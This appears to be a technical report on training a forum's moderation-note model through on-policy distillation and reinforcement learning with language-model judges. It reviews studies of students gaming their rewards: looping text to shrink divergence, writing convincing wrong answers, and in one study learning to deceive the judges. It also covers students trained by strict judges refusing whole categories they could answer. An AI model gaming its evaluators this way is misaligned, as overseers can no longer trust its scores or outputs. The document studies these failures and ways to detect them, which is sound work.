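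Training on the teacher's texts requires only the texts, so the teacher can be any model whose provider permits this use. The reverse-KL reward requires the teacher's probability for each token the student chose, which in practice usually means an open-weight teacher. The two models should also split text into tokens the same way, or their probabilities can't be compared token by token. If the teacher returns only text, it can continue a note that the student has half written, and the student can then train on the continuation. Song and Zheng describe this method as responsive to the student's history, although the training data stay fixed once collected.

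A teacher from the student's own family solves the vocabulary problem but raises the risk of subliminal learning.

### Scores, costs and lost behaviour

Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model, on a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts. The trained model scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table compares ways of improving it further and includes figures from the Qwen3 team, who started from a similar model.

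| Further training | AIME 2024 | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: more teacher texts | 60% to about 70% (extrapolated) | 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, plus 3.4 × 10²¹ for the teacher to write the texts |
| Thinking Machines Lab: on-policy distillation | 60% to 70% | 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, including the teacher's |
| Qwen team: reinforcement learning | 55.0% to 67.6% | 17,920 GPU hours |
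| Qwen team: on-policy distillation | 55.0% to 74.4% | 1,800 GPU hours |

On-policy distillation was therefore about 9 times cheaper than more supervised training if the teacher's texts already existed, and about 30 times cheaper if the teacher still had to write them. Both ratios depend on the extrapolation, since nobody trained this student on the 2 million prompts it was estimated to need.

The comparison with reinforcement learning leaves out the training needed to produce the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab improved the base model with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps because it only had to learn a way of solving the problems that reinforcement learning had already found. A forum with a good teacher can skip that longer search, unless it wants a student better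 than its teacher.

The method can also restore abilities that a model loses in later training. Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. Qwen3-8B answered 18% of questions about them correctly and scored 85% on an instruction-following test. Training it on the documents alone raised the document score to 43% but cut the instruction-following score to 45%. With 30% ordinary chat mixed in, the scores were 36% and 79%. The team then ran on-policy distillation on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and the scores rose to 41% and 83%.

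After teaching the student a new set of rules, the forum could use this method with last month's student teaching tone and format. It should leave the new rules out of those prompts, because last month's student would teach the old rules. Training on fixed text may work badly here, even if the text comes from the right model. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B in the ordinary way on its own answers, the model got worse at following instructions. The company suggests that every finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so training moves the model away from the version that wrote them.

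### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

By 2026 several developers were using on-policy distillation to train large models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers. Experiments the same year showed that a teacher's test scores poorly predict how well it teaches.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, gave one 1.5-billion-parameter student two different teachers. The first was a copy of the student that had been improved by reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The second was a 7-billion-parameter model from the student's own series, which scored slightly higher than the first teacher, but the student didn't improve. When the larger model taught the improved copy, the copy lost nearly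 everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that the larger model had learned from the same data as the student and had little new to teach it.

The share of tokens that appeared in both the student's and teacher's lists of most likely next tokens rose from about 72% to 91% in the successful run, but stayed flat from the start in the failed run. A short trial run can therefore reveal an unsuitable teacher.

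Training the student on the teacher's texts first can sometimes fix a poor match between teacher and student. Li and colleagues did this with 200,000 answers from the teacher before starting on-policy distillation, and the student stayed ahead of one that had skipped this step. The first student had more training in total, which may explain part of its lead. There is still good reason to expect a benefit, because a student can't be rewarded for a useful phrase it never writes, and the teacher's texts show it such phrases from the start.

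Long outputs are harder to correct. In one test, the teacher took over from the student partway through a solution. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. It became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000, and in the 15,000-token run the instability began at the end of the answers and spread towards the start. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, likewise found that models acting as their own teachers, with the solution in view, got worse on long reasoning traces. The forum's 200-token notes are much shorter than the outputs in these tests.

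The choice of training posts is a more likely problem for the forum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained students only on mathematics problems they were failing. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. When the training problems weren't concentrated on failures, the same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points. A loop that collects training examples from deferred posts similarly concentrates on hard cases, so the note-writing student should also train on removed posts picked at random.

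### Repetition that the teacher agrees with

Reverse KL may be hackable, because the teacher's probability for each token depends on what the student has already written, and the student can write something that makes almost any continuation predictable. Thinking Machines Lab calls it "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behaviour.

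Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, found that students do this by repeating themselves. On a fixed set of mathematics prompts, on-policy distillation raised the share of answers stuck in a loop from 16.8% to 48.4%. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The researchers then built texts that repeated such phrases different numbers of times, and found that sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When they let the teacher continue from these loops, choosing the most likely token each time, it kept repeating the phrase in 93% of cases.

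Once the student is in a loop, the rewards are close to zero, so they don't push it to stop repeating itself. The loop also lowers the average divergence, which makes the output look better than it is. In one loop, the median divergence was 0.0004 per token. Suppose a note has 50 ordinary tokens with a divergence of 0.5 each, followed by 950 repeated tokens at 0.0004. Its average is 0.025, one-twentieth of the 0.5 it would have been if the student had stopped before the loop. The researchers are less certain why students start looping more often, but they suspect an interaction between the training objective and the teacher's response to repeated text.

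The proposed remedy, TIDE, ignores tokens on which the models largely agree and makes two corrections. The first limits the penalty when the student writes a token that the teacher considers very unlikely, by replacing the ordinary reward a with 2(e^(a/2) − 1), which never falls below −2. The reward of −1.39 for "banned" becomes −1, and a reward of −10 becomes −1.99. Without this limit, the 1% of tokens with the most negative rewards contributed nearly half of the total gradient, the signal that changes the student's weights.

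When the student gives too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens, TIDE trains it directly towards the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, so the student can learn a token without first writing it by chance. Each type of correction uses the 20% of positions where the disagreement it addresses is greatest.

The researchers tested TIDE on nine sets of mathematics problems, with Qwen3-8B teaching Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The student solved 6.9% of the problems before training, and the teacher solved 36.6%.

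| Training method | Problems solved | Average length in tokens | Answers without a final result in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 6.9% | 22,395 | 65.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.3% | 5,261 | 17.1% |
| AOPD, an earlier correction method | 18.3% | 5,894 | 4.7% |
| TIDE | 20.3% | 7,294 | 5.4% |

With a more closely matched teacher and student, ordinary on-policy distillation solved 45.7% and TIDE raised this only to 46.7%. The tests covered only mathematics and these two pairs of models. The student in the table started as a raw base model, so a warm-up on the teacher's texts might have prevented some of the looping.

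These results make overlap harder to use as a sign of progress. Li and colleagues found that training only on tokens in both models' lists worked about as well as using the student's full list. Yu and colleagues found that training only on the 60% of positions where the models agreed most left the student at 7.2%, while training on the 20% where they disagreed most raised it to 14.6%. Both results can hold because Li and colleagues selected candidate tokens at each position, while Yu and colleagues selected positions in the text. Repetition also raises overlap, so rising overlap is a sign of progress only if the student's texts are still readable.

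### Does fresh text prevent teacher hacking?

Earlier work by Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, seems to suggest the opposite. They define teacher hacking as a student getting closer to its teacher while moving away from the truth the teacher imitates. They found it when the student trained on a fixed set of texts, but not when it trained on newly generated ones, including texts it had written itself.

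The truth is normally unknown, so the researchers used a 3-billion-parameter model as an "oracle" and defined its answers as correct. They trained a smaller teacher and an even smaller student on a limited number of the oracle's answers, then trained the student on the teacher. They could then measure how far the student was from both the oracle and the teacher on new prompts. The main task was summarising news articles.

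With one fixed set of teacher texts and 50 passes over it, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, even on new prompts, but its distance from the oracle first fell and then rose. In ordinary overfitting, the student would also stop getting closer to the teacher on new prompts. When the teacher or the student wrote fresh texts for every pass, both distances kept falling, whichever direction of KL divergence was used. The student also didn't move away from the oracle in the first one to three passes over the fixed texts. The effect was stronger when the same number of texts covered fewer prompts, except in translation, and weaker when the teacher wrote several answers to each prompt.

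The two studies use the same name for different failures, so their results don't conflict. Tiapkin and colleagues studied a student that learns the teacher's imperfections from texts it has seen too often. Fresh text prevents this by giving the student more varied examples. Yu and colleagues studied a student whose text makes the teacher's corrections useless. This can happen only when the student writes the text it trains on. Looping was also much less likely in the earlier experiments, because summaries and translations are short and both models had learned from the same oracle before distillation began. The oracle, itself a language model, might also have missed some loops because it too would assign high probability to repeated text.

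Neither kind of fresh text corrects a teacher that is simply wrong, such as one that always cites an outdated rule.

### Choosing between teacher texts, correction and a mixture

If the teacher returns only text, or the notes are short and follow a few patterns, training on the teacher's texts may be enough. The forum should then have the teacher write notes for many different posts and train for only a few passes. If the loop retrains every night on the same store, one pass a night adds up to 30 in a month, so the store needs a steady supply of new notes. Tiapkin and colleagues also suggest a warning sign that needs no oracle. On a log-log plot against training time, the student's distance from the teacher fell along a straight line with fresh text, but with fixed text it deviated from that line when hacking began.

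This kind of training is failing if the student predicts the teacher's notes well but its own notes get worse towards the end. Engineers who can access the teacher's probabilities can check for this by comparing them with the student's, on both the teacher's notes and the student's. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) offers a way to reduce the problem by mixing hard and soft labels, without the student writing anything during training.

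On-policy correction makes more sense when outputs are long enough for errors to build up and the teacher's probabilities are available. Generating text during training takes time, but the student doesn't always have to write full answers. Song and Zheng report an experiment that began with short student texts and gradually lengthened them. This cut the training time for Qwen3-8B-Base from 148 hours to 53, with accuracy within half a point. But very short texts hurt a weaker model on unfamiliar subjects.

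For most forums, the safest start is to warm up the student on the teacher's notes, then have the teacher correct the student's own, with some teacher notes still in each round. In Tiapkin and colleagues' summarising experiment, replacing 10% of the fixed texts with the student's fresh ones stopped the student from moving further from the oracle, and replacing half avoided teacher hacking completely. Teacher-written text also helps against repetition. Song and Zheng report that in MiniLLM, an early on-policy method, reverse KL could keep falling while the student learned repeated, short or meaningless answers, unless the training mixed in the teacher's sampling and adjusted for length.

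Divergence from the teacher is therefore a poor measure of success for any method that includes the student's own text. If overlap doesn't rise in the first part of a run, the teacher probably doesn't suit the student. If the notes keep getting longer, repeat phrases or hit the length limit, the student may be looping, and a simple program can count such notes every night. The moderators should also read a random sample of finished notes without knowing which model wrote them. If their ratings stop rising while the divergence keeps falling, the engineers should stop training and return to the last version of the student whose notes the moderators liked.

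## Using the judge's verdicts as a reward

When the teacher's token probabilities aren't available, the judge's scores for finished notes can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The student then learns to produce whatever scores well, including notes that the judge scores too highly.

### Scoring a group of answers

Several of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each removed post, the student writes a group of notes and the judge scores each one. The software then computes every note's advantage:

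advantage = (note's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the student writes eight notes and the judge scores them 9, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 4 out of 10. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the best note has an advantage of +1.90, the 7s have +0.63, the 6s have 0, the 5 has −0.63 and the 4s have −1.26. Training makes the tokens in notes with a positive advantage more likely and those in notes with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one update.

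Every token in a note gets the same advantage, so a polite opening is penalised if the note later cites the wrong rule. This averages out over many groups, because polite openings also appear in notes that score well.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the student, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and computation the second model would need. Because the advantage depends entirely on the other answers to the same prompt, engineers often sample many of them, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. With a trained reward model as the judge, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the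 harder MATH set.

Scoring each note relative to its group cancels some of the judge's errors. If the judge scores every note about a post two points too low, the advantages stay the same. But if it prefers longer notes, those get higher advantages in every group, and the student learns to write longer notes. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Four notes scoring 6.0 and four scoring 6.1 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 2 and 10.

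The judge has to score every note, which is expensive. A run of 120 steps, with 32 posts per step and eight notes per post, takes 30,720 verdicts. At the forum's price of 100 units each, that is about 3.1 million units, or two and a half times the daily cost of the classifier's loop.

### Keeping the student near its starting point

As training continues, the student may start writing text unlike anything the engineers used to test the judge. They can discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the score:

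penalised score = judge's score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The penalty is the reverse KL divergence from on-policy distillation, but it compares the student with its own earlier version instead of a teacher. The weight β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the student close to that earlier version.

In the simplest case, training maximises the raw score minus a penalty on the whole note, weighted by β. The best possible student then multiplies each note's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose good notes score 1, bad notes score 0 and the student initially writes good notes 10% of the time. The share of good notes rises to 23% with β = 1 and to 94% with β = 0.2. GRPO's normalised scores change these figures, but a smaller β still gives the judge's preferences more influence, including any mistaken ones.

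### What the student learns from its judge

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested which of a judge's opinions affect a student's answers to new questions. In 814 training runs, they taught Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering was worthwhile only if the answer had a more than 50% chance of being accepted.

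Each run trained a student with GRPO on 750 questions, using groups of eight and a KL weight of 0.2, then tested it on about 750 others. The graders included an answer key, five open-weight judges of roughly the students' size, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic. The judges did not see the correct answers, except for the Qwen judge in some runs. The researchers also built graders whose errors they placed by hand.

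GRPO only compares answers within a group, but the judge's strictness still matters because "I don't know" earns a fixed reward. In a group of eight where the judge accepts three answers, rejects four, and the other is "I don't know", each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.21 and "I don't know" has +0.13. If the judge wrongly rejects the three good answers too, "I don't know" has the highest advantage in the group, at +2.65.

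The students learned very little from what the graders knew about individual answers. Yue and Vance compared each trained student with an untrained one that followed a simple rule. The untrained student sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained on the questions where its answers agreed least, abstaining as often as the trained student did. On a scale where always being right scores 100 and always abstaining scores 50, training with the answer key did 0.8 points worse than this rule. Training with Sonnet did 0.3 points better, and training with a judge that saw the correct answers did 1.0 points better, but both of these improvements could be due to chance.

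Training corrected some wrong answers but made nearly as many right answers wrong. Much the same happened when the student trained on its own majority vote, with no outside knowledge. Compared with training on that vote, using the graders' knowledge corrected only 0.4 to 1.2 more answers per hundred new questions. A reward can only favour answers that the student already gives, and the grader isn't available when the student answers new questions.

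Mistakes about individual answers didn't spread much either. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After its students had trained, it accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to the training questions, because they had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward. On new questions, it accepted only 35% to 36% of their wrong answers, as expected by chance.

The judge's mistakes about a whole category did spread to other questions in that category. The training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the Qwen judge at its strictest setting rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before, but only 1% of present-day ones. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know",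 Llama could still correctly name 94% of the capitals it had refused.

The judge also gave many correct answers a high probability. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital for the Roman Republic but rejected it, because at this setting it accepted only answers it rated above 98%. The researchers had set the threshold this high because at the default the judge accepted 70% to 80% of answers, and students learned to answer nearly everything.

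Any grader this strict has to reject many correct answers:

minimum share of right answers rejected = 1 − share of answers accepted / share of answers that are right

About 83% of Llama's sampled answers to these questions were right. A judge that accepts only 35% of the answers must therefore reject at least 58% of the right ones, even if it never accepts a wrong one. The judge can still affect which right answers it rejects.

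To test whether the rejections caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied the judge's verdicts into a fixed grader and changed only those on the 12 correct answers about former states. They set this grader to accept about as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused to give 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them all. With a stricter grader based on another judge, four rejections were enough for Llama to refuse 85%.

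The students were also more extreme than their judges. Llama refused most of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted. Similarly, training on hard labels can make a student always repeat a mistake that its judge makes often.

### Why accuracy and abstention didn't reveal the problem

A strict judge mostly changed which questions its student refused, not how many. For every 100 new questions, students trained with strict judges refused 25.5 that they knew the answer to. Students trained with an answer key plus random rejections refused 26.6 such questions at the same overall rate of abstention. Monitoring accuracy and abstention would have shown little difference between the two groups.

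In the experiment with 12 changed verdicts, the students that lost the category abstained slightly less overall, on 6% of questions compared with 8%. Their score was 2.7 points lower, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between runs.

The forum could have this problem if its note-writing student can refer an author to a moderator instead of explaining the removal. Suppose 2% of removed posts quote an insult to complain about it, and the judge rejects most of the student's notes about them. The student may learn to refer all these authors to a moderator, but the overall referral rate would rise by at most 2 percentage points. The forum would notice the change only if it tracked referrals for each kind of post.

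### Judge panels and the student's own vote

In Yue and Vance's tests, a panel of judges didn't avoid this problem, because its members often made the same mistakes. When one judge rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges separated right answers from wrong ones better than the individual judges did, but when it was just as strict as they were, it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers about former states.

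Taking the answer key from the student's own votes worked better. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained student. If at least 20 agreed, their shared answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows results on PopQA, the dataset that included the capitals.

| Grader | Qwen's score | Llama's score | Known former-state capitals refused: Qwen | Llama |
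|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Sonnet, without the answers | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, with the answers | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Student's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen judge, default threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |
| Panel of five, accepting 35% | 65.5 | 67.6 | 85% | 95% |

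Across both students and three datasets, training on the student's own vote scored only 0.2 points lower on average than training with the answer key. The gap was 3.4 points for Qwen on TriviaQA because Qwen was overconfident there. When 20 to 25 of its samples agreed, their answer was right only 47% of the time. Requiring 27 to agree fixed this, but engineers would need some labelled questions to know that they should raise the threshold.

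The forum can't take a vote on whole notes, because no two will be identical. It could take a vote on a short part of the answer, such as which rule the post broke, and have the judge assess the rest.

The study covers answers of a few words, students with 7 to 8 billion parameters and training with small add-ons (LoRA). Most comparisons rest on two to six runs, and both lost categories the researchers identified came from PopQA. Smaller students showed the same effect more weakly. On open-ended requests, the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so the researchers couldn't test whether the effect occurs there too.

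### Improvement without an answer key

Rewards from a judge can improve a student when no answer key exists, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment with summaries. In Yue and Vance's experiments, rewards from Sonnet raised both students' scores on all three datasets, although Sonnet had no access to the correct answers. Much of the improvement came from students learning when to abstain.

A good judge's verdicts can be a better reward than a poor answer key. On the dataset NQ-open, the key accepted only certain wordings and rejected 37% to 39% of right answers. Llama scored 61.1 before training, 59.8 after training with the key and 65.2 after training with Sonnet as the judge. In four of six Qwen runs with the key, the student ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. Sonnet's verdicts also helped determine which answers counted as right in the final test, which could favour the students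 trained on them, but human annotators agreed with its verdicts on 93% of a sample.

### Over-optimisation

The judge's score is only an estimate of quality. If the student keeps training to raise that score, true quality can stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then trained students to score well with the smaller models. The students' scores from the large model first rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gain from training followed the formula

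gain = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the student's KL divergence from its starting point, and a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. At e times that distance, or about 2.7 times, the whole gain is gone.

Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A larger student gained less from training but didn't over-optimise noticeably more. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the student closer to its starting point, but true quality at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

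Later work found similar limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the gain grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the student is allowed. Once K is well above log M, letting the student move further doesn't help. More comparisons do help, but slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

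Training with a language-model judge can fail without the student improving first. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained students with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The judges saw the problem and the student's solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for the smaller student, which solved 33% of new problems before training.

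| Judge | New answers the judge accepts, before and after | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% to 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% to 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% to 58% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% to 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% to 88% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% to 100% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% to 94% | 21% |

Across 12 combinations of judge and student, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. As a control, Wang repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. The larger student improved by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller student showed no clear gain even with correct answers. The judges therefore don't fully explain why it failed to improve, but they can explain why it got so much worse.

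The training logs would have been misleading. For most combinations, accuracy on the student's training samples rose, in one case from 50% to 72%. In the four combinations Wang checked, the rise was mostly because the student's random samples had become more like its usual answer. Training hardly changed its accuracy when it always chose the most likely next token. Engineers should therefore test the student on new cases in the way it will run.

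Wang also tested whether a judge is easier to exploit when it is only slightly more capable than the student. The results suggest that the judge's accuracy matters more. Judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong answers by the end, and the larger judge in each family did better. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than its student.

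Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used the same model as student and judge. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems without showing its reasoning, accepted or rejected its answers, and was then trained to prefer the accepted ones. Zhou withheld the correct answers from the model and used them only to measure accuracy. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of new answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When correct answers determined the preferences instead, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy didn't widen in this way.

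The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the student's accuracy is

gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The judge can overstate the student's accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy, so the risk is greatest when the student is often wrong. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy before training was 84%, and the judge overstated its accuracy after training by only 9 points. If 95% of the forum's notes are already acceptable, the judge can overstate that share by at most 5 points, but if only 40% are acceptable, it could overstate the share by up to 60.

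Other judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges passed 55% of them, even though all three had to accept an answer for it to pass. When this panel was used as the reward, the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge that was not used in training also accepted more of them.

These results seem to conflict with Yue and Vance's finding that rewarded mistakes mostly don't spread beyond the training questions. The difference is probably that a student can reuse a convincing way of presenting a calculation on almost any problem, but can't reuse a wrong capital for another country. Yue and Vance did find that the form of an answer spread. When a grader rewarded long answers, students wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Their KL penalty also protected the students. Without it, two Llama runs with a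 lenient judge ended with about half their original accuracy.

### Judges that reason

The forum's notes have no single correct answer, so experiments on open-ended requests are a closer match. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as the standard of quality. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores, then used the judges' scores as the reward for training three student models.

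Students trained with judges that gave a score immediately first got better and then got worse by gpt-oss-120b's standard, while the scores from their training judges kept rising. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Neither did a KL penalty or rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request.

Students trained with judges that reasoned before scoring kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. But when the researchers read the best student's outputs, they found that it had learned to deceive judges instead of answering well. It also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, which preferred the student's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions didn't stop the student from deceiving it.

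Agreement measured before training did not predict these differences. A 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics and an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned both agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b, scoring 89.7 and 89.3 out of 100, yet their students behaved very differently. Testing a judge on ordinary answers can show that it is accurate at the start, but not how it will handle answers optimized to get high scores from it.

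### Reducing the risk

The most reliable remedy is to give the judge a reference to check the answer against. When Yue and Vance's Qwen judge had the correct answers and used its default threshold, students trained on its verdicts did well on PopQA and kept answering questions about former states. When the researchers made the same judge accept only 35% of answers, Llama again refused many questions about those states' capitals, so an overly strict judge can cause refusals even when it has reference answers. For the forum's notes, the reference could be a moderator's record of which rule the post broke and why.

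Without a reference answer, the judge can work out its own answer before it assesses the student's. When Zhou told a judge to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. Like the student's own vote, this fixes an answer before the one under review can influence it. When the reward came from a judge that solved the problem without seeing the student's answer, false acceptances stayed near zero, but the student's accuracy didn't improve.

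Having the judge write its own solution before grading works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, this helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one worse. The method also suits answers that software can compare exactly. The forum's judge could first decide which rule a post broke and then check whether the note cites that rule, but this wouldn't show whether the note is polite or clear.

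Simpler changes to the prompt have smaller and less predictable effects. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested ten judges that handle both images and text on answers with misleading explanations. Telling the judges to be conservative increased their rejections of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question first increased these rejections by 13%, but the effects varied from judge to judge.

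A stronger judge usually helps, but size alone is a poor guide. In Wang's experiments, three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of the smaller student's wrong answers. Zhou found that a 14-billion-parameter judge still accepted 77% of the wrong answers that the 4-billion-parameter student had learned to write. Another option, described in *DeepSeekMath*, is to keep retraining the reward model on the student's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data. For the forum, moderators would need to label the new answers, or the reward model could inherit the judge's mistakes.

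Before training, engineers can look for categories the student is likely to abandon. Yue and Vance suggest taking answers on which the untrained student's samples nearly all agree, having the judge score them, and counting the rejections in each category. This needs no human labels. At the strictest setting, the count predicted fairly well which categories Llama would refuse most, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation was only 0.14 when the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did.

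The categories also have to be narrow enough to show where the judge fails. Judges rejected only 18% of Llama's confident right answers about capitals, the lowest rate of any category with enough questions to compare, because most of those questions were about familiar countries. That low average hid the judges' errors on former states, which were in the same category. The forum should therefore look separately at unusual cases, such as quoted insults and posts in a minority language, and have moderators check some of the rejected notes. If the notes are good, the engineers should fix the judge before they train the student.

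Raising the reward for abstaining is not a good substitute for a stricter judge. When Yue and Vance raised it from 0.5 to 0.85 and left the Qwen judge at its default threshold, no category was lost. But the judge still rewarded wrong answers, and the Qwen student gave twice as many wrong answers as one trained with the answer key.

Moderators' blind ratings of saved versions of the student can show when to stop training, as with on-policy distillation, but small samples aren't enough. If moderators approve 80% of 200 notes from one version and 75% of 200 from the next, the difference could easily be chance, though with 1,000 notes from each it probably isn't. The sample also needs enough notes from each important category.

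A stronger language model can screen the saved versions more cheaply, but its verdicts shouldn't determine when training stops. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, following gpt-oss-120b's verdicts would have meant continuing to train for as long as the student got better at deceiving it.

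## Keeping a running loop accurate as cases, policies and models change

A student that confidently allows a new slang insult never defers the posts that contain it, so retraining on deferred posts can't correct the mistake. Suppose the insult is an ordinary word used in this new sense in 500 posts a day, or 0.5% of the stream, and the student allows them all with 99% confidence. The deferral rate and the student's average confidence hardly change, so monitoring them won't reveal the mistake.

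Statisticians call this selective labelling, because an earlier decision selects which cases get a label. Deferring more posts doesn't solve it. If the forum doubled its deferral rate, its costs would nearly double, but posts the cheap model labels with 99% confidence would still not reach the judge.

### Auditing the posts the student keeps

The remedy is the audit sample. Checking 1% of the 90,000 posts that the student keeps each day gives a sample of 900. If the student normally disagrees with the judge on 2% of them, the audit finds about 18 disagreements a day. If the rate doubles to 4%, it finds about 36. An alarm set at 30 disagreements a day would catch this increase on the first day nearly nine times out of ten, and would go off by chance about twice a year.

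The slang is harder to detect because the audit includes only about five of the 500 posts. They raise the daily count from 18 to about 23, which is within normal variation. The weekly total would be about 160 instead of 126, enough to show that something had changed but not what. Reading the disagreements would reveal the slang sooner, since the same word would keep appearing.

Five posts are also too few to estimate a category's error rate well. Even if all five were judged correctly, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 45%. When an audit of n posts finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 posts.

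Stratified sampling sets the number of audited posts for each group instead of leaving it to chance. The engineers don't know about the slang in advance, but they can group posts by topic, language, age of account or words that have recently become common. Suppose one group consists of the 500 slang posts. The judge checks 100 of them and 800 of the other 89,500, and disagrees with the student on 98 and 16 respectively. The overall rate has to weight each group by its size:

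overall disagreement = sum over groups of (group's share of kept posts × disagreement rate in that group)

This gives 0.56% × 98% + 99.44% × 2%, or about 2.5%. Dividing the 114 disagreements by 900 would give 12.7%, which is too high because the audit oversamples slang posts.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested whether it helps to monitor groups separately, using answers from AI assistants. A cheap judge scored every answer and a strong judge scored a sample. Li then made the answers on one topic worse in a way the cheap judge couldn't detect. When the decline was mild, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the strong judge checked 30% of the answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it at the same sampling rates.

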